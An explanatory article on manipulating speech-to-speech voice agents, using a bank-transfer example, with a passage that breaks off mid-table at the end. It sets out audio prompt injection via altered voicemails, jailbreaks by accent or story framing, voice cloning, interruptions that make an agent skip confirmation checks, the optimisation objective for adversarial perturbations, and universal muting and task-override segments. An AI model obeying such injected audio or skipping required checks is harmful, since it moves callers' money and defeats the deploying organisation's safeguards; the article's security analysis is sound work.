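# Manipulating speech-to-speech voice agents: signal, identity and interaction attacks, wrong actions and liability

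## How does a speech-to-speech voice agent work?

A voice agent is a computer system that talks with callers and can act for them through other software, such as by looking up an order, booking a table or moving money between accounts. Its central part is a language model, a neural network that produces text or other symbols one unit at a time, each based on what came before. The conventional design converts the caller's speech to text before passing it to the language model. An audio language model takes in sound and reasons over it, and a speech-to-speech model is an audio language model that answers in speech without relying on a separate transcript. This matters for security because sound carries more than words, and anything that reaches the language model can influence what the agent does.

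Suppose a customer calls a bank's voice agent and says "move 200 dollars to savings". The bank is the deploying organisation, meaning the one that offers the agent to callers, not the one that developed the model.

### The request in a cascade

In a cascade, separate components for speech recognition, language modelling and speech synthesis run one after the other. A voice activity detector first decides when the customer has finished, traditionally after about 300 milliseconds of silence (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*). The recogniser transcribes the sentence, and the language model receives the text with the bank's instructions and a list of available tools. It outputs a tool call, a structured request to outside software, such as `transfer(amount=200, from="checking", to="savings")`. The customer never said which account the money should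 come from, so the model either fills that in or asks. The bank's software runs the transfer and returns a result, the language model writes a reply, and the synthesiser speaks it.

If the recogniser writes 300 instead of 200, the language model has nothing to check the figure against. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists accumulated transcription errors among the weaknesses of cascades, along with the loss of paralinguistic information, the non-verbal content of speech such as accent, emotion and manner of speaking. Cascades are also slow. Lu and colleagues put the minimum delay before a reply at roughly half a second, even when the detector needs only 100 milliseconds. But cascades also help defenders, because everything the caller contributes passes through readable text that a filter can inspect before the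 language model acts on it.

### The same request as sound

NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) documents an open speech-to-speech model in enough detail to follow the request all the way through. Say the sentence lasts two seconds. The system measures the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 200 snapshots. An encoder condenses these by a factor of eight into 25 vectors of 1,024 numbers, one for every 80 milliseconds of speech, and a projection layer maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. At each 80-millisecond step *t* the language model then receives a weighted sum:

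x(t) = a(t) + w(t−1) + 2·f(t−1)

Here a(t) is the projected sound, w(t−1) is the piece of reply text the model produced one step earlier, and f(t−1) is the last symbol in a separate channel for function calls. From these inputs the model predicts the next symbol of the reply text and of the function channel at the same time. The function channel usually carries only padding. When a request needs a tool, the model writes a start marker, the tool's name and arguments, and an end marker to the channel. The surrounding software plays a preset phrase while the tool runs, then places the result in the same channel. The model continues from that result, and a separately trained synthesiser turns its reply text into speech.

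The system goes from the customer's speech to a tool call without first converting the speech to text. A side branch produces a transcript that developers can display or store, but the language model never receives it, so it doesn't affect how the agent interprets the customer's request. NVIDIA added this branch after training the main model and trained it with the encoder and language model frozen. The transcript can affect when the agent speaks, because a fallback mechanism uses it to force a reply to start or stop if the model mishandles an interruption.

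### What reaches the language model, and what a text filter misses

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of feeding sound to a language model.

With discrete tokens, the system replaces each short frame of sound with numbered entries from fixed codebooks, so the language model processes speech as a string of integers, much as it does text. One entry approximates a frame only crudely, so audio codecs use residual vector quantisation. The first codebook gives the closest match to the frame's vector z, the second encodes the remaining error, and so on, so that the chosen entries add up to approximately z (z ≈ q₁ + q₂ + … + q_K). Mimi, the codec in the French laboratory Kyutai's open model Moshi, uses 12.5 frames a second and eight codebooks. The two-second request, which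 is five words in writing, becomes 25 frames and 200 tokens.

How much of the voice survives depends on the tokeniser. According to Lu and colleagues, the units researchers used around 2020 and 2021 preserved what was said but lost the speaker's identity and prosody, the melody and rhythm of speech. Later compression codecs such as EnCodec reproduced the sound faithfully, but their tokens represented meaning poorly for the language model. Mimi and similar designs constrain the first codebook to carry meaning and use the others for acoustic detail.

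Continuous features skip the codebook. The encoder's vectors go through a learned projection straight into the language model, as they do in VoiceChat. More of the acoustic detail survives, and Aloufi and colleagues point out that this also enlarges the surface through which audio can affect meaning. A hybrid input, in the sense of Chen and colleagues, fuses both forms: embeddings of the tokens plus projected features. (Lu and colleagues use "hybrid" for something else, a model in which text leads the generation of speech.)

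A transcript of the bank call reads "move 200 dollars to savings" whether the customer gave an order or asked a puzzled question. Unless the recogniser also labels speakers, the line reads the same if the customer's brother said it from across the room or if it came from a television. The transcript may also leave out that the customer was saying "wait" over the agent's voice at that moment. Good tokens and continuous features can retain all of this information, which helps the agent respond appropriately but also gives an attacker more to manipulate, including the sound itself, the speaker's apparent identity and the course of the conversation. In *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions*, a survey of attacks on audio agents, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) stress that perceiving speech correctly does not establish who spoke, whether the words were meant for the agent, or whether the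 speaker has instruction authority, meaning that their words may cause a given action.

A text filter on the side transcript can fail because it examines one decoding of the sound while the language model works from another, and nothing in VoiceChat's design forces the two to agree. An altered recording could yield a harmless transcript and a harmful tool call. The filter also misses any evidence in the audio that isn't in words. Its check may also come too late. OpenAI describes guardrail checks that run on transcripts over a side connection while the browser's audio continues separately, so they don't automatically pause the conversation.

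Aloufi and colleagues propose that anyone testing an audio model should first state its type, using a taxonomy with two axes. The first is system type, which can be cascaded, audio-text multimodal (sound influences the reasoning directly, but text remains central to instructions and output) or audio-native (the model reasons in speech itself). The second is input representation, which can be discrete or continuous. They argue that earlier attack studies mixed these types and so could not attribute failures to a design. This criticism seems fair, but their own experiments do not resolve the problem because both models they tested, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, are audio-text multimodal with continuous input. Comparing spoken with typed prompts on these models can show that the form of input matters, but not whether a cascaded or audio-native model would have done better.

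### Full-duplex operation and tool calls

A half-duplex agent waits for the caller to stop before it speaks. A full-duplex agent keeps listening while it talks, so the caller can say "no, 300" halfway through the confirmation, or murmur "mm-hm" without stopping it. The system has to decide continually whether the caller is interrupting or just acknowledging. Lu and colleagues classify systems by where this decision is made: in a module outside the language model, in a small predictor that reads the model's internal state, or in the model's own stream of output tokens. Moshi uses the third approach. Every 80 milliseconds it predicts a piece of text, a piece of its own speech and a piece of the user's speech, and it goes silent when it predicts that the user has started talking. Its developers report a delay of about 200 milliseconds in practice. Lu and colleagues caution that architecture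 only determines what a system could do, and that training data determines which interruptions it handles properly.

Tool calls are hard to fit into a conversation that never pauses, since a bank's database takes time to return a result. VoiceChat builds the function channel into the speech model. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models*, by a second NVIDIA team (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), uses a separate text model instead. The speech frontend learns to produce a delegation token about 640 milliseconds after the user stops speaking, followed by a holding phrase of about a second. The phrase fills the silence and gives the streaming transcriber time to finish. The transcript then goes to the text backend, which makes the tool calls and returns a sentence that the frontend repeats word for word.

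On a function-calling test with synthetic speech, the frontend emitted the token for 92.0% to 97.2% of the requests that needed a tool, and the rest never reached the backend. With its 30-billion-parameter backend, the whole system rejected 81.2% of requests for which no tool was suitable. A more accurate external recogniser raised the average score from 73.0% to 74.6%, a modest gain that suggests the transcript had become important again.

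Delegation matters for filtering mainly because the backend acts on text, so a filter placed in front of it examines exactly what the backend will use, as in a cascade. The frontend still works from sound, however, and it decides whether to delegate and what the customer hears in the meantime. An attacker could therefore target either the frontend or the backend.

OpenAI's current voice model, GPT-Live, divides the work in the same way. According to OpenAI, the voice model handles the conversation, while a backend chosen by the developer looks things up and completes tasks. In the company's older Realtime API (an interface through which developers connect their own software), the voice model could select the tools itself. How the two halves of GPT-Live communicate is only partly public. Hu and colleagues found the design of its delegation signal unclear, although OpenAI's prompting guide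 tells developers to have the voice model produce a special marker before any answer that depends on backend work. The guide also warns that a spoken "I'm checking that" does not confirm that any work has begun, so OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* advises developers to track the transcript, the audio played and the backend's progress separately. OpenAI says the application, which in the example is the bank's own software, is responsible for permissions, confirmations and business records.

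### Services and open models in late 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-Live-1 to developers on 10 September 2026, with support for telephone calls (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*, 2026). The voice layer costs five cents a minute. OpenAI bills the backend separately, according to its *GPT-Live 1* model page. Version 1.1 followed on 19 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio*. Microsoft (2026) made voice agents generally available in its Foundry service on 18 November.

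*Introducing Eleven Realtime* (Kim, 2026) launched two ElevenLabs models in October and recommended the larger one for customer support. It calls them speech-to-speech models, but one section is headed "Built on cascaded architecture". A buyer therefore cannot rely on the product label to tell whether the system transcribes the caller's speech before the language model processes it.

Other current services include Phonic 1 and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0. Diario TI reports that these two scored 87.1 and 86.9 on the speech index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, ahead of GPT-Live-1 with a GPT-6 Astra backend (83.2) and Eleven Realtime Max (77.3). Google does not appear in that comparison, but its current offering is Gemini 3.8 Live, according to Journal du Net's *ElevenLabs lance Eleven Realtime, des modèles speech-to-speech plus rapides et plus précis*. VoiceChat is the recent open model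 with full-duplex operation and built-in tool calls, and Moshi's weights have been public since September 2024. Wang and colleagues also list LFM2.5-Audio-1.5B, a compact model that takes speech input, produces speech output and can run on a local device.

Automated agents answered customers well before speech-to-speech agents did. Lu and colleagues trace the use of modular systems on real calls to Ant Group in 2021 and to Alibaba's customer-service product in 2022. The evidence that speech-to-speech agents are in live use is largely testimonials. OpenAI quotes Yelp's chief technology officer, who reports "meaningful improvements in call handling rates" from an agent that takes restaurant reservations and food orders. It also quotes a health-care company that replaced its cascade for conversations with patients. OpenAI selected these customers, and its announcement gives neither the number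 of deployments nor an error rate on live calls.

In a controlled test with simulated callers, Hu and colleagues measured task completion rates of 68.1% for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 and 78.4% for a text-only model, GPT-5.2, on 213 customer-service scenarios about airlines, IT support and medical staffing. They gave the simulated callers the agents' text instead of their speech, so the figures exclude errors in speech synthesis. These agents now appear to take real orders from real callers, but how often they get those orders wrong is not publicly known.

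### Terms for attackers and attacks

Security researchers describe an attack by what the attacker knows, what result the attacker wants, and which part of the input the attacker controls.

| Term | Meaning | On the telephone |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The attacker has the model's architecture and weights | The bank runs a freely downloadable model, and the attacker prepares a sound against a copy at home |
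| Grey-box | The attacker has partial knowledge | The attacker knows which open model the bank's agent derives from, but not how the bank adapted it |
| Black-box | The attacker can only observe inputs and outputs | The attacker rings the bank repeatedly and learns from the replies |
| Targeted | The attacker wants one particular output | A doctored sound makes the agent send 200 dollars to an account of the attacker's choice |
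| Untargeted | Any wrong output will do | Interference on the line makes the agent get the amount wrong, in whatever direction |
| Direct injection | The attacker is the user and controls the instructions | A caller tells the agent that the transfer limit does not apply today |
| Indirect injection | A third party controls only material that the model should treat as data | A customer asks the agent to summarise a voicemail in which the sender has hidden an instruction |

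From here on, "audio prompt injection" means the indirect kind. Jailbreaks, which try to get a model past its safety training, are usually direct. Direct and indirect attacks are easy to tell apart when a user types a question and attaches a recording. This is harder on a phone call, where the customer's instructions, the voicemail and the voice of the brother across the room all arrive in a single audio stream. Chen and colleagues observe that audio can serve as data and instruction at the same time.

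Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The rate depends on what counts as success. In 100 calls to the bank, an agent might agree aloud to a forbidden transfer 60 times, issue the tool call 35 times and move money 20 times, because the bank's software refused the other 15. A study could report a rate of 60%, 35% or 20%. Chen and colleagues report average rates of 79% to 96% across 13 models and six kinds of misbehaviour, for user requests that were not used to develop the attack. They judged success from the models' text output. They also assumed that the attacker had white-box knowledge, arguing that many developers publish their weights or release close relatives of their commercial models.

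## What do signal-level, identity-level and interaction-level manipulation mean?

An attacker who wants a bank's voice agent to send money to the wrong account can alter the call audio, impersonate the customer, or steer the conversation until the agent skips a check. These approaches are called signal-level, identity-level and interaction-level manipulation, respectively. The terms come from a July 2025 company blog post, *Adversarial Threats in Speech AI*, in which Carmiel (2025) wrote that audio models are vulnerable to all three. Carmiel uses the terms once, in a closing list of reasons to secure these models, and never defines them.

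The rest of the post sorts attacks by the kind of speech model, by how much the attacker knows, and by whether the attacker wants one particular output. In one example, a second of background noise makes a recogniser write "execute" where the speaker said "do not execute". In another, an imitated voice gets past a biometric check. Carmiel also imagines small changes to the audio that cause a customer-service bot to take a misrouted action, meaning one that the entitled person did not ask for, such as a transfer of funds. In the last example, altered translations during a multilingual support call produce a wrong confirmation, for which the company may be liable. He cites no experiment or incident for any of these, so they illustrate what might happen but are not evidence of how often it does.

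Carmiel also has a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief executive of Meaning, which offers security testing for voice systems and detection of adversarial attacks, and his post ends with an invitation to get in touch. He doesn't seem to have relied on the three levels himself, either. In Gradient Flow's *The Enterprise Guide to Voice AI Threat Modeling and Defense*, an interview from about the same time, he and his colleague Roy Zanbel sort threats by the attacker's knowledge and tools, such as cloned voices and automated agents that make the calls. They also predict that every attack on text models will move to the raw audio signal, because speech-to-speech models leave no text to inspect. This prediction is too sweeping, since some systems still use text. In Hu and colleagues' frontend-backend design, for example, the component that makes the tool calls works from text.

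### The judgement behind each level

Each label corresponds to a judgement that the agent has to get right before it acts. Signal-level manipulation concerns what the caller said, identity-level manipulation concerns who said it and what authority they have, and interaction-level manipulation concerns what state the conversation has reached.

Signal-level manipulation changes the sound so that the model interprets it differently from a human listener, and the agent mistakes what the caller said. A typical case is a recording that a person hears as "savings" and the model processes as the name of another payee. In *Voice Agents*, a survey of how spoken requests turn into actions, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that one wrong name or number can change the operation even when the system gets the rest of the sentence right.

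Identity-level manipulation makes the agent wrong about who is speaking, or about whose words it should obey. A cloned voice belongs here even though it is artificial sound, because a human listener would hear the same words as the model and might well be fooled too. The agent can also make the second mistake when it knows who is speaking. Suppose the customer's adult son may check her balance but not move her money. If he rings, gives his own name and gets a transfer, the agent has misjudged his instruction authority. Xu and colleagues likewise separate verifying a speaker from authorising a request.

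Interaction-level manipulation steers the agent through timing, tone, persistence or the order of turns. The agent typically misjudges the state of the conversation, such as whether the caller has finished, agreed to something or withdrawn an earlier request. Xu and colleagues use t_end for the moment when the speaker appears to have finished, and t_commit for the moment when the system lets its current interpretation govern a stored record, a plan or an executable request. Until that second moment, which they call the commitment boundary, the system can revise its interpretation freely. A later correction may require it to cancel or reverse something.

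Suppose the customer says "move 200 dollars to savings", pauses, and adds "no, to the joint account". An agent that acts during the pause sends the money to the wrong place, although it recognized every word and identified her correctly. Starting early can make a system respond faster. In one system that Xu and colleagues describe, predicting the end of a turn up to 2.56 seconds ahead cut the average delay by about 505 milliseconds, but used 28.4% extra computation on guesses. Starting early is harmless as long as the system can discard the right work when the customer interrupts. An agent may fall silent when she says "wait" but still make the transfer.

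Persistence and tone fit this scheme less neatly. When a caller argues for ten minutes until the agent waives a limit, the agent may have stopped applying the rule without misinterpreting anything about the conversation. Such cases count as interaction-level because of the means the caller used, but asking which judgement went wrong gives no clear answer.

Xu and colleagues offer some independent support for this division. They treat perceiving speech, attributing it to a speaker and an addressee, and deciding when to rely on an interpretation as separate abilities, though they don't use Carmiel's labels and attacks are not their main subject. They add that these abilities need not operate in a fixed order and that revising one can change the others, which is a reason to expect real attacks to cross the levels.

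### When does a wrong inference become a security failure?

Wang and colleagues give a formal account of the identity level. An agent receives a sound x in a context c. A process G infers the speaker s and the addressee d, the person or system for whom the words were meant. A policy P then decides whether this speaker may cause the requested operation u:

(ŝ, d̂) = G(x, c)

â = P(ŝ, d̂, u, c)

a* = P(s*, d*, u, c)

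Hats mark the values the agent infers, and stars mark the true values. P returns 1 to permit the operation and 0 to refuse it. Security fails when â = 1 and a* = 0, meaning the inferred speaker and addressee would justify the operation but the true ones would not.

Suppose a customer is on the line with the agent when her brother says to her from across the room, "you should move 200 dollars to savings." The true speaker is the brother and the true addressee is his sister. If the agent infers that the customer was speaking to it, the policy permits the transfer, which it would have refused given the true speaker and addressee. Confusing two joint account holders who have the same rights is harmless by this standard, because â and a* are both 1. In the opposite error, the agent takes the customer for a stranger and turns her away, so â = 0 and a* = 1. Wang and colleagues do not count this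 as a security failure, although the customer still can't reach her money.

The formula uses the same u and c on both sides, so it assumes that the agent has understood the request and the situation. This leaves out the other two levels. If a doctored sound replaces "savings" with a new payee, and customers may pay new payees, then â and a* are both 1. The formula registers no failure while the money goes astray. A natural extension, which Wang and colleagues do not make, is to let the agent be wrong about these terms too:

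â = P(ŝ, d̂, û, ĉ)

a* = P(s*, d*, u*, c*)

Signal-level manipulation now mainly produces a wrong û. Identity-level manipulation mainly produces a wrong ŝ or d̂, or a failure to apply the limits on what that speaker may do. Interaction-level manipulation mainly produces a wrong ĉ. The extension must also count it as a failure when the agent carries out û but the caller asked for a different u*, even if the policy allows both.

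So far we have treated P as a fixed rule, which is reasonable if the bank's own software checks permissions. If the language model instead decides whether to allow a transfer based on its written instructions, a caller can change P itself, as the persistent caller does by talking the agent out of a limit. With a separate software check, the same caller could still get the model to request the transfer, but the software would refuse it.

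### One bank call, attacked in three ways

In each of the following versions, 200 dollars leaves a joint account for an account that the bank has never paid before.

In the signal-level version, one of the account holders calls and asks the agent to move 200 dollars to savings. A video playing beside her contains a sound an attacker prepared. She hears nothing odd, but the model processes her request as a payment to the attacker. The agent correctly identifies the caller and the stage of the call but mistakes the operation she requested.

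In the identity-level version, the attacker calls the bank using a clone of the account holder's voice and asks for the payment in plain words. The agent interprets the request correctly but wrongly attributes it to her.

For the interaction-level version, suppose the bank adds a rule that the other account holder must confirm any payment to a new payee by text message during the call. The caller is one of the two holders. She talks over the agent as it explains that it has to wait, then says "right, that's done, so go ahead". The agent treats the confirmation as received. It has correctly identified her and her request, and she is entitled to make that request, but the call has not reached the stage at which the bank allows the payment.

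The agent could issue the same tool call in all three attacks, so the bank could not tell from its transaction record which one took place. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the recording with the model's interpretation of it, establish who called, and check whether the confirmation arrived before the payment. An organisation that keeps only the transcript and the transaction record may be unable to distinguish the attacks.

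### How other taxonomies divide the same attacks

Wang and colleagues follow sound through an agent to its effects in the world, and divide the path into six areas. Acoustic Sensing covers the capture and processing of sound. Provenance and Authority covers who spoke, to whom, and with what permission. State and Reasoning covers what the agent does with the information and what it stores, and Tool and Action Execution covers the resulting operations. Edge–Cloud Runtime covers how work is split between a local device and remote servers, and Lifecycle Transformation covers changes to the model before or after deployment.

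The survey classifies each attack by the area in which its "primary mechanism" acts. The first two areas match the signal and identity levels fairly well, and State and Reasoning covers part of the interaction level, such as changes of framing or speaking style that weaken a refusal. The survey also covers much that the three levels miss. An attacker can poison a tool's description so that the agent picks the wrong tool, overload the system, or tamper with the model during training. An attacker can also get the agent to store a false preference that affects another call weeks later, whereas the three levels more naturally describe a single conversation. However, none of the survey's attack types concerns interruptions or the timing of turns.

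Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, sort attacks by the layer at which the attacker intervenes:

- **Semantic:** the attacker changes the words, for instance by wrapping a harmful request in a story or hiding it among harmless questions.
- **Acoustic:** the attacker changes how a voice delivers the request, through accent, emotion, age, gender or speaking style.
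- **Signal:** the attacker alters the waveform, either with computed noise or with ordinary processing such as echo and compression.
- **Embedding:** the attacker manipulates the model's internal representation of speech, such as its audio tokens.

The semantic layer covers attacks that work through wording alone, which have no obvious place among Carmiel's labels. For example, a caller can wrap a forbidden request in a fictional story without altering the audio or lying about who is calling, and may do it in a single sentence. Among the working definitions, the interaction level comes closest to covering this attack if the agent mistakes the real request for part of a game.

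The word "signal" is narrower here than in Carmiel's phrase, because the acoustic layer is treated separately. Feng and colleagues turned 100 harmful requests into speech and played them to ten open models. The plain requests drew unsafe answers 7.1% of the time on average. The researchers also tried up to 20 versions of each request, varying the accent, emotion and other speech characteristics, and counted a success if any version worked. This raised the rate to 45.8%. Altering the waveform under the same rule gave 22.3%. Putting the request in a story gave 37.6%, but without the 20 tries, so that figure is not directly comparable with the other two. On a telephone line, 20 tries could mean asking the same question 20 times.

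These results don't settle how to classify a change of voice, but a workable rule is to classify it by why it succeeds. If an angry or urgent tone works because it puts pressure on the agent, as it might on a human clerk, the attack is interaction-level. If an accent weakens the model's refusal, even though a person would understand the request and answer it the same way in any accent, the attack is closer to signal-level. If a different apparent age makes the agent believe it is talking to another customer, the attack is identity-level.

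The main limit of the four layers is that Feng and colleagues count an attack as successful only when an evaluator judges the model's response unsafe. If an impostor politely asks for a routine transfer, the reply looks harmless, so the attack is not counted. Feng and colleagues discuss manipulation over several turns mainly in their review of benchmarks, and their experiments included no multi-turn attacks, full-duplex systems or commercial models. The embedding layer is also hard to reach by telephone, since a caller controls only the sound. But an attacker can search for harmful tokens on a copy of the model and convert them to audio, and the attack then becomes a signal-level one.

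The table places the same attacks in each scheme. Where the researchers do not mention an attack, the placement follows from their definitions.

| Attack | Three levels | Six areas (Wang and colleagues) | Four layers (Feng and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed noise that changes the model's output | Signal | Acoustic Sensing | Signal |
| Harmful request in many accents and emotions | Signal or interaction | State and Reasoning | Acoustic |
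| Cloned voice making a routine request | Identity | Provenance and Authority | Not covered |
| Requests that escalate over several turns | Interaction | State and Reasoning | Semantic |
| Interruption that makes the agent skip a check | Interaction | No matching attack type | Not covered |
| False description of a tool | Not covered | Tool and Action Execution | Not covered |
| Behaviour planted during training | Not covered | Lifecycle Transformation | Acoustic, if emotion or accent triggers it |

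Other researchers divide the field differently. *VoiceSHIELD-Small* (2026) sorts attacks by method, with prompt injection, social engineering and adversarial audio among its four categories. *Aegis* (2026) sorts them more by the attacker's goal, testing five scenarios that include privilege escalation, data poisoning and attacks on authentication. No scheme has become standard, so two studies of "adversarial audio" or "voice attacks" may have tested quite different things.

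### Cases that cross the levels

Suppose an attacker has hidden a command in a song playing in the customer's kitchen, and the model can detect it but she cannot. This is signal-level manipulation because the attacker has altered the sound. AudioHijack, the attack by Chen and colleagues, relies on the same gap between human and machine hearing. But the agent also makes a mistake about identity if it obeys, because the command did not come from the customer. An agent that attributed the sound correctly would ignore the song even if it picked up every hidden word. Wang and colleagues classify commands hidden in other audio under Acoustic Sensing and instructions planted in material that the agent is analysing under Provenance and Authority, though a single recording could qualify for both.

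Attacks on speaker verification, which checks from a voice sample whether a speaker is who they claim to be, raise a similar problem. An attacker might add noise that a human listener barely notices but that makes the verifier accept the wrong person. The method is signal-level, because the machine and the human process the audio differently, but the resulting error is about identity, so it makes sense to use both labels.

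A backdoor is a hidden behaviour planted in a model and set off by a particular trigger. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) built one that is triggered by a particular person's ordinary voice and corrupts the transcript of what that person says. The agent gets the customer's words wrong, which looks like a signal-level failure, but the attacker has changed the model, and nobody impersonates anyone or alters the audio during the call. The attack falls outside all three definitions, which assume that the manipulation arrives during the call, and is better described as Lifecycle Transformation.

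When the agent takes the overheard brother's remark for an order, it makes an identity-level error even though there is no attacker. Someone near the telephone could also cause the same error on purpose. The brother's voice can affect the state of the conversation too. If he speaks while a full-duplex agent is reading back the details of a transfer, the agent has to decide whether he is addressing it, whether to stop talking, and whether his words change the request. Xu and colleagues note that interruptions raise the attribution problem again in this way. An agent that takes his "yeah, fine" for the customer's consent is wrong about who spoke, and therefore about whether she has agreed.

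## How can an altered signal change what the model hears?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model produce an output the attacker chose. A model receives a recording as a long list of numbers, and its output depends on all of them. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second, each second of speech gives an attacker 16,000 numbers to adjust. Each adjustment can be tiny because the attacker chooses them all to push the output the same way, so their effects add up inside the model while a listener notices little or nothing.

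### The attacker's objective

Suppose a customer asks a bank's voice agent to summarise a voicemail, and an attacker has had the chance to alter the voicemail first. The attacker's problem is to

minimise over δ: −log P(y | x + δ, c)

subject to: ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original voicemail, written as a list of samples, and δ is the list of changes the attacker adds to it. The context c is everything else the model receives, such as the bank's instructions and the customer's request. The target y is the output the attacker wants, which could be a sentence, a tool call or nothing. P(y | x + δ, c) is the probability that the model produces y when it receives the altered voicemail in that context.

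A language model produces its output piece by piece, so the probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. If the model gives each of ten pieces a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.35. The negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, here about 1.05, which falls towards zero as the target's probability approaches 1.

An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate how much a slight change to each sample would raise or lower this sum. The attacker then shifts every sample a little in the helpful direction, recalculates, and repeats until the model produces the target. Without the weights, the attacker must estimate the helpful direction from the model's replies, which usually takes many more attempts.

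The constraint keeps the perturbation small. ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. A peak limit caps the change to any single sample. An energy limit caps the sum of the squared changes, so a few samples can change more if the rest change little.

### Size and audibility

A perturbation at 1% of the amplitude of the speech lies 40 decibels below it:

20 · log₁₀(0.01) = −40 dB

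Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so the perturbation has one ten-thousandth of the speech's power. If the speech reaches the ear at 60 decibels, the perturbation reaches it at 20, which is quieter than the background noise in most rooms.

A single figure for a whole recording is only a rough guide to what people notice. A loud sound hides quieter ones that are close to it in pitch and time, an effect called auditory masking, so a hiss that is inaudible under a vowel can be obvious in the pause that follows. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) used masking to hide their changes. A study with human listeners supported their claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible, and the attack made the recogniser produce the full sentence they had chosen in 100% of cases. The two later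 attacks on audio language models described below also depend on going unnoticed, but neither was tested with human listeners.

### From transcripts to behaviour

Early attacks targeted systems that only label or transcribe speech. In January 2018, *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava) described an attack on a speech classifier, which assigns a clip a label from a fixed set. The attack produced the chosen label 87% of the time without knowledge of the model's parameters, and in 89% of cases the added noise did not change how listeners perceived the clip. Carlini and Wagner published a gradient-based attack on full speech-to-text systems that year.

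*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) studies the opposite way of hiding commands. People can hear the audio but take it for noise, while a machine recognises it as words.

Attacks on audio language models use the same mathematics for a harder problem. According to Chen and colleagues, an attacker who targets a recogniser typically controls the whole input and only has to change one transcript into another. With an audio language model, the attacker may control only part of the input and has to steer an open-ended reply. The earliest attempt they found, by Bagdasaryan and colleagues in 2023, was a proof of concept on two models, and a listener could hear the changes. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) reports that the older attacks also typically assume the user is silent. A user who speaks at the same time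 often disrupts a perturbation that depends on precise values.

Speech recognisers are still worth attacking because cascaded voice agents depend on them. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) presents new attacks on speech recognition, though its experiments ran offline on public models and recordings. Many other papers study jailbreaks that use altered audio, where the attacker has little need to hide the sound.

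### A changed word, a changed task, or silence

Carmiel gives an example of a changed word, in which a recogniser writes "execute" for "do not execute". The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022) has a medical version, in which a patient asks for help and the system registers that all is well. Both are illustrations rather than results, but they are plausible because an attacker who can replace a full sentence can presumably remove a "not". If the agent works from a transcript, an investigator can find the changed word by comparing the transcript with the recording.

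Antipov (2026), in *Вы сказали «привет», а ИИ услышал «переведи $5000»*, reports an even larger change, from a greeting to an order to transfer $5,000. The cause was a backdoor like the one Krčo and colleagues built, not an altered sound.

A changed task is harder to find. The model may receive every word correctly and still do something other than what the user asked, such as transcribing a recording it should have translated. A transcript of the user's words won't reveal the problem, so the investigator has to examine the reply or the tool call.

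Silence means the model returns nothing or replies that the recording is empty. The harm depends on which words go missing, although this looks like the mildest of the three effects. If the customer says "no, cancel that" and the agent registers nothing, her earlier instruction stands.

### One sound for every recording

The objective above produces a perturbation for one recording. An attacker who doesn't know what a caller will say needs a universal perturbation, meaning a fixed sound that works with many recordings. To find one, the attacker minimises the same objective, averaged over a large sample of speech.

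*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) alters the signal by placing a short audio segment before the speech. In the muting attack, this segment makes the model return no output. The natural target y is the symbol that ends a model's reply, so that the model stops before producing a word.

In the task-override attack, researchers gave the model Qwen2-Audio a written instruction to translate speech into French, but the attacker's audio segment made it transcribe the speech in English instead. The researchers checked this by measuring how much the output differed from a correct English transcript and identifying the output's language. The attacker changed only the audio, so altering the data was enough to override the written instruction.

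The selective version mutes the model only when the speech has a certain property, such as being in a particular language. An organisation that tested its agent in English could miss an attack that affects only Spanish speakers, whose calls would then fail for no visible reason.

For all of these attacks, the attacker needs the model's weights to craft the segment. The researchers tested the attacks with a limit on the segment's peak amplitude and report that it did not significantly weaken the muting attack. The other attacks also remained effective. The researchers conclude that the limit makes the segment effectively undetectable to human listeners, but this seems too strong. For the selective attack, the limit was 0.02. If samples run from −1 to 1, as is usual, 0.02 is 34 decibels below the loudest possible sample, but speech is mostly much quieter than that. If the speech had an average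 amplitude of 0.1, noise at the limit would be only 14 decibels below it. The segment also comes before the speech, so there is nothing to mask it.

The paper also suggests that the segments are difficult to detect because they resemble random noise. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can Withstand Chat-Audio Attacks?*, conclude the opposite about earlier perturbations, which they say often sound like random noise and are easy for listeners to detect. People can hear a short burst of hiss on a telephone call, but it might not worry them because they expect hiss on telephones.

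### The Chat-Audio Attacks benchmark

Yang and colleagues tested what happens without any optimisation. Their benchmark, Chat-Audio Attacks, starts from 360 English utterances, 120 each from two collections of television dialogue and one of volunteers' recordings. A speech synthesiser read each one aloud to give a clean baseline. The researchers then made four kinds of change:

- small edits to the wording that mostly kept the meaning, such as "recommendations" for "suggestions";
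- an emotional tone, or background music, opposite to the emotion of the original;
- audible noise from nature, industry or other people;
- loud tones below or above the range of human hearing.

Yang and colleagues tested six models on 1,320 altered recordings. They report 1,680 adversarial samples, but that total includes 360 clean ones. GPT-4o rated how well each reply answered the original utterance, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the ratings for three of the models.

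| Recording | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.45 | 3.58 | 3.50 |
| Edited wording | 3.94 | 3.15 | 3.05 |
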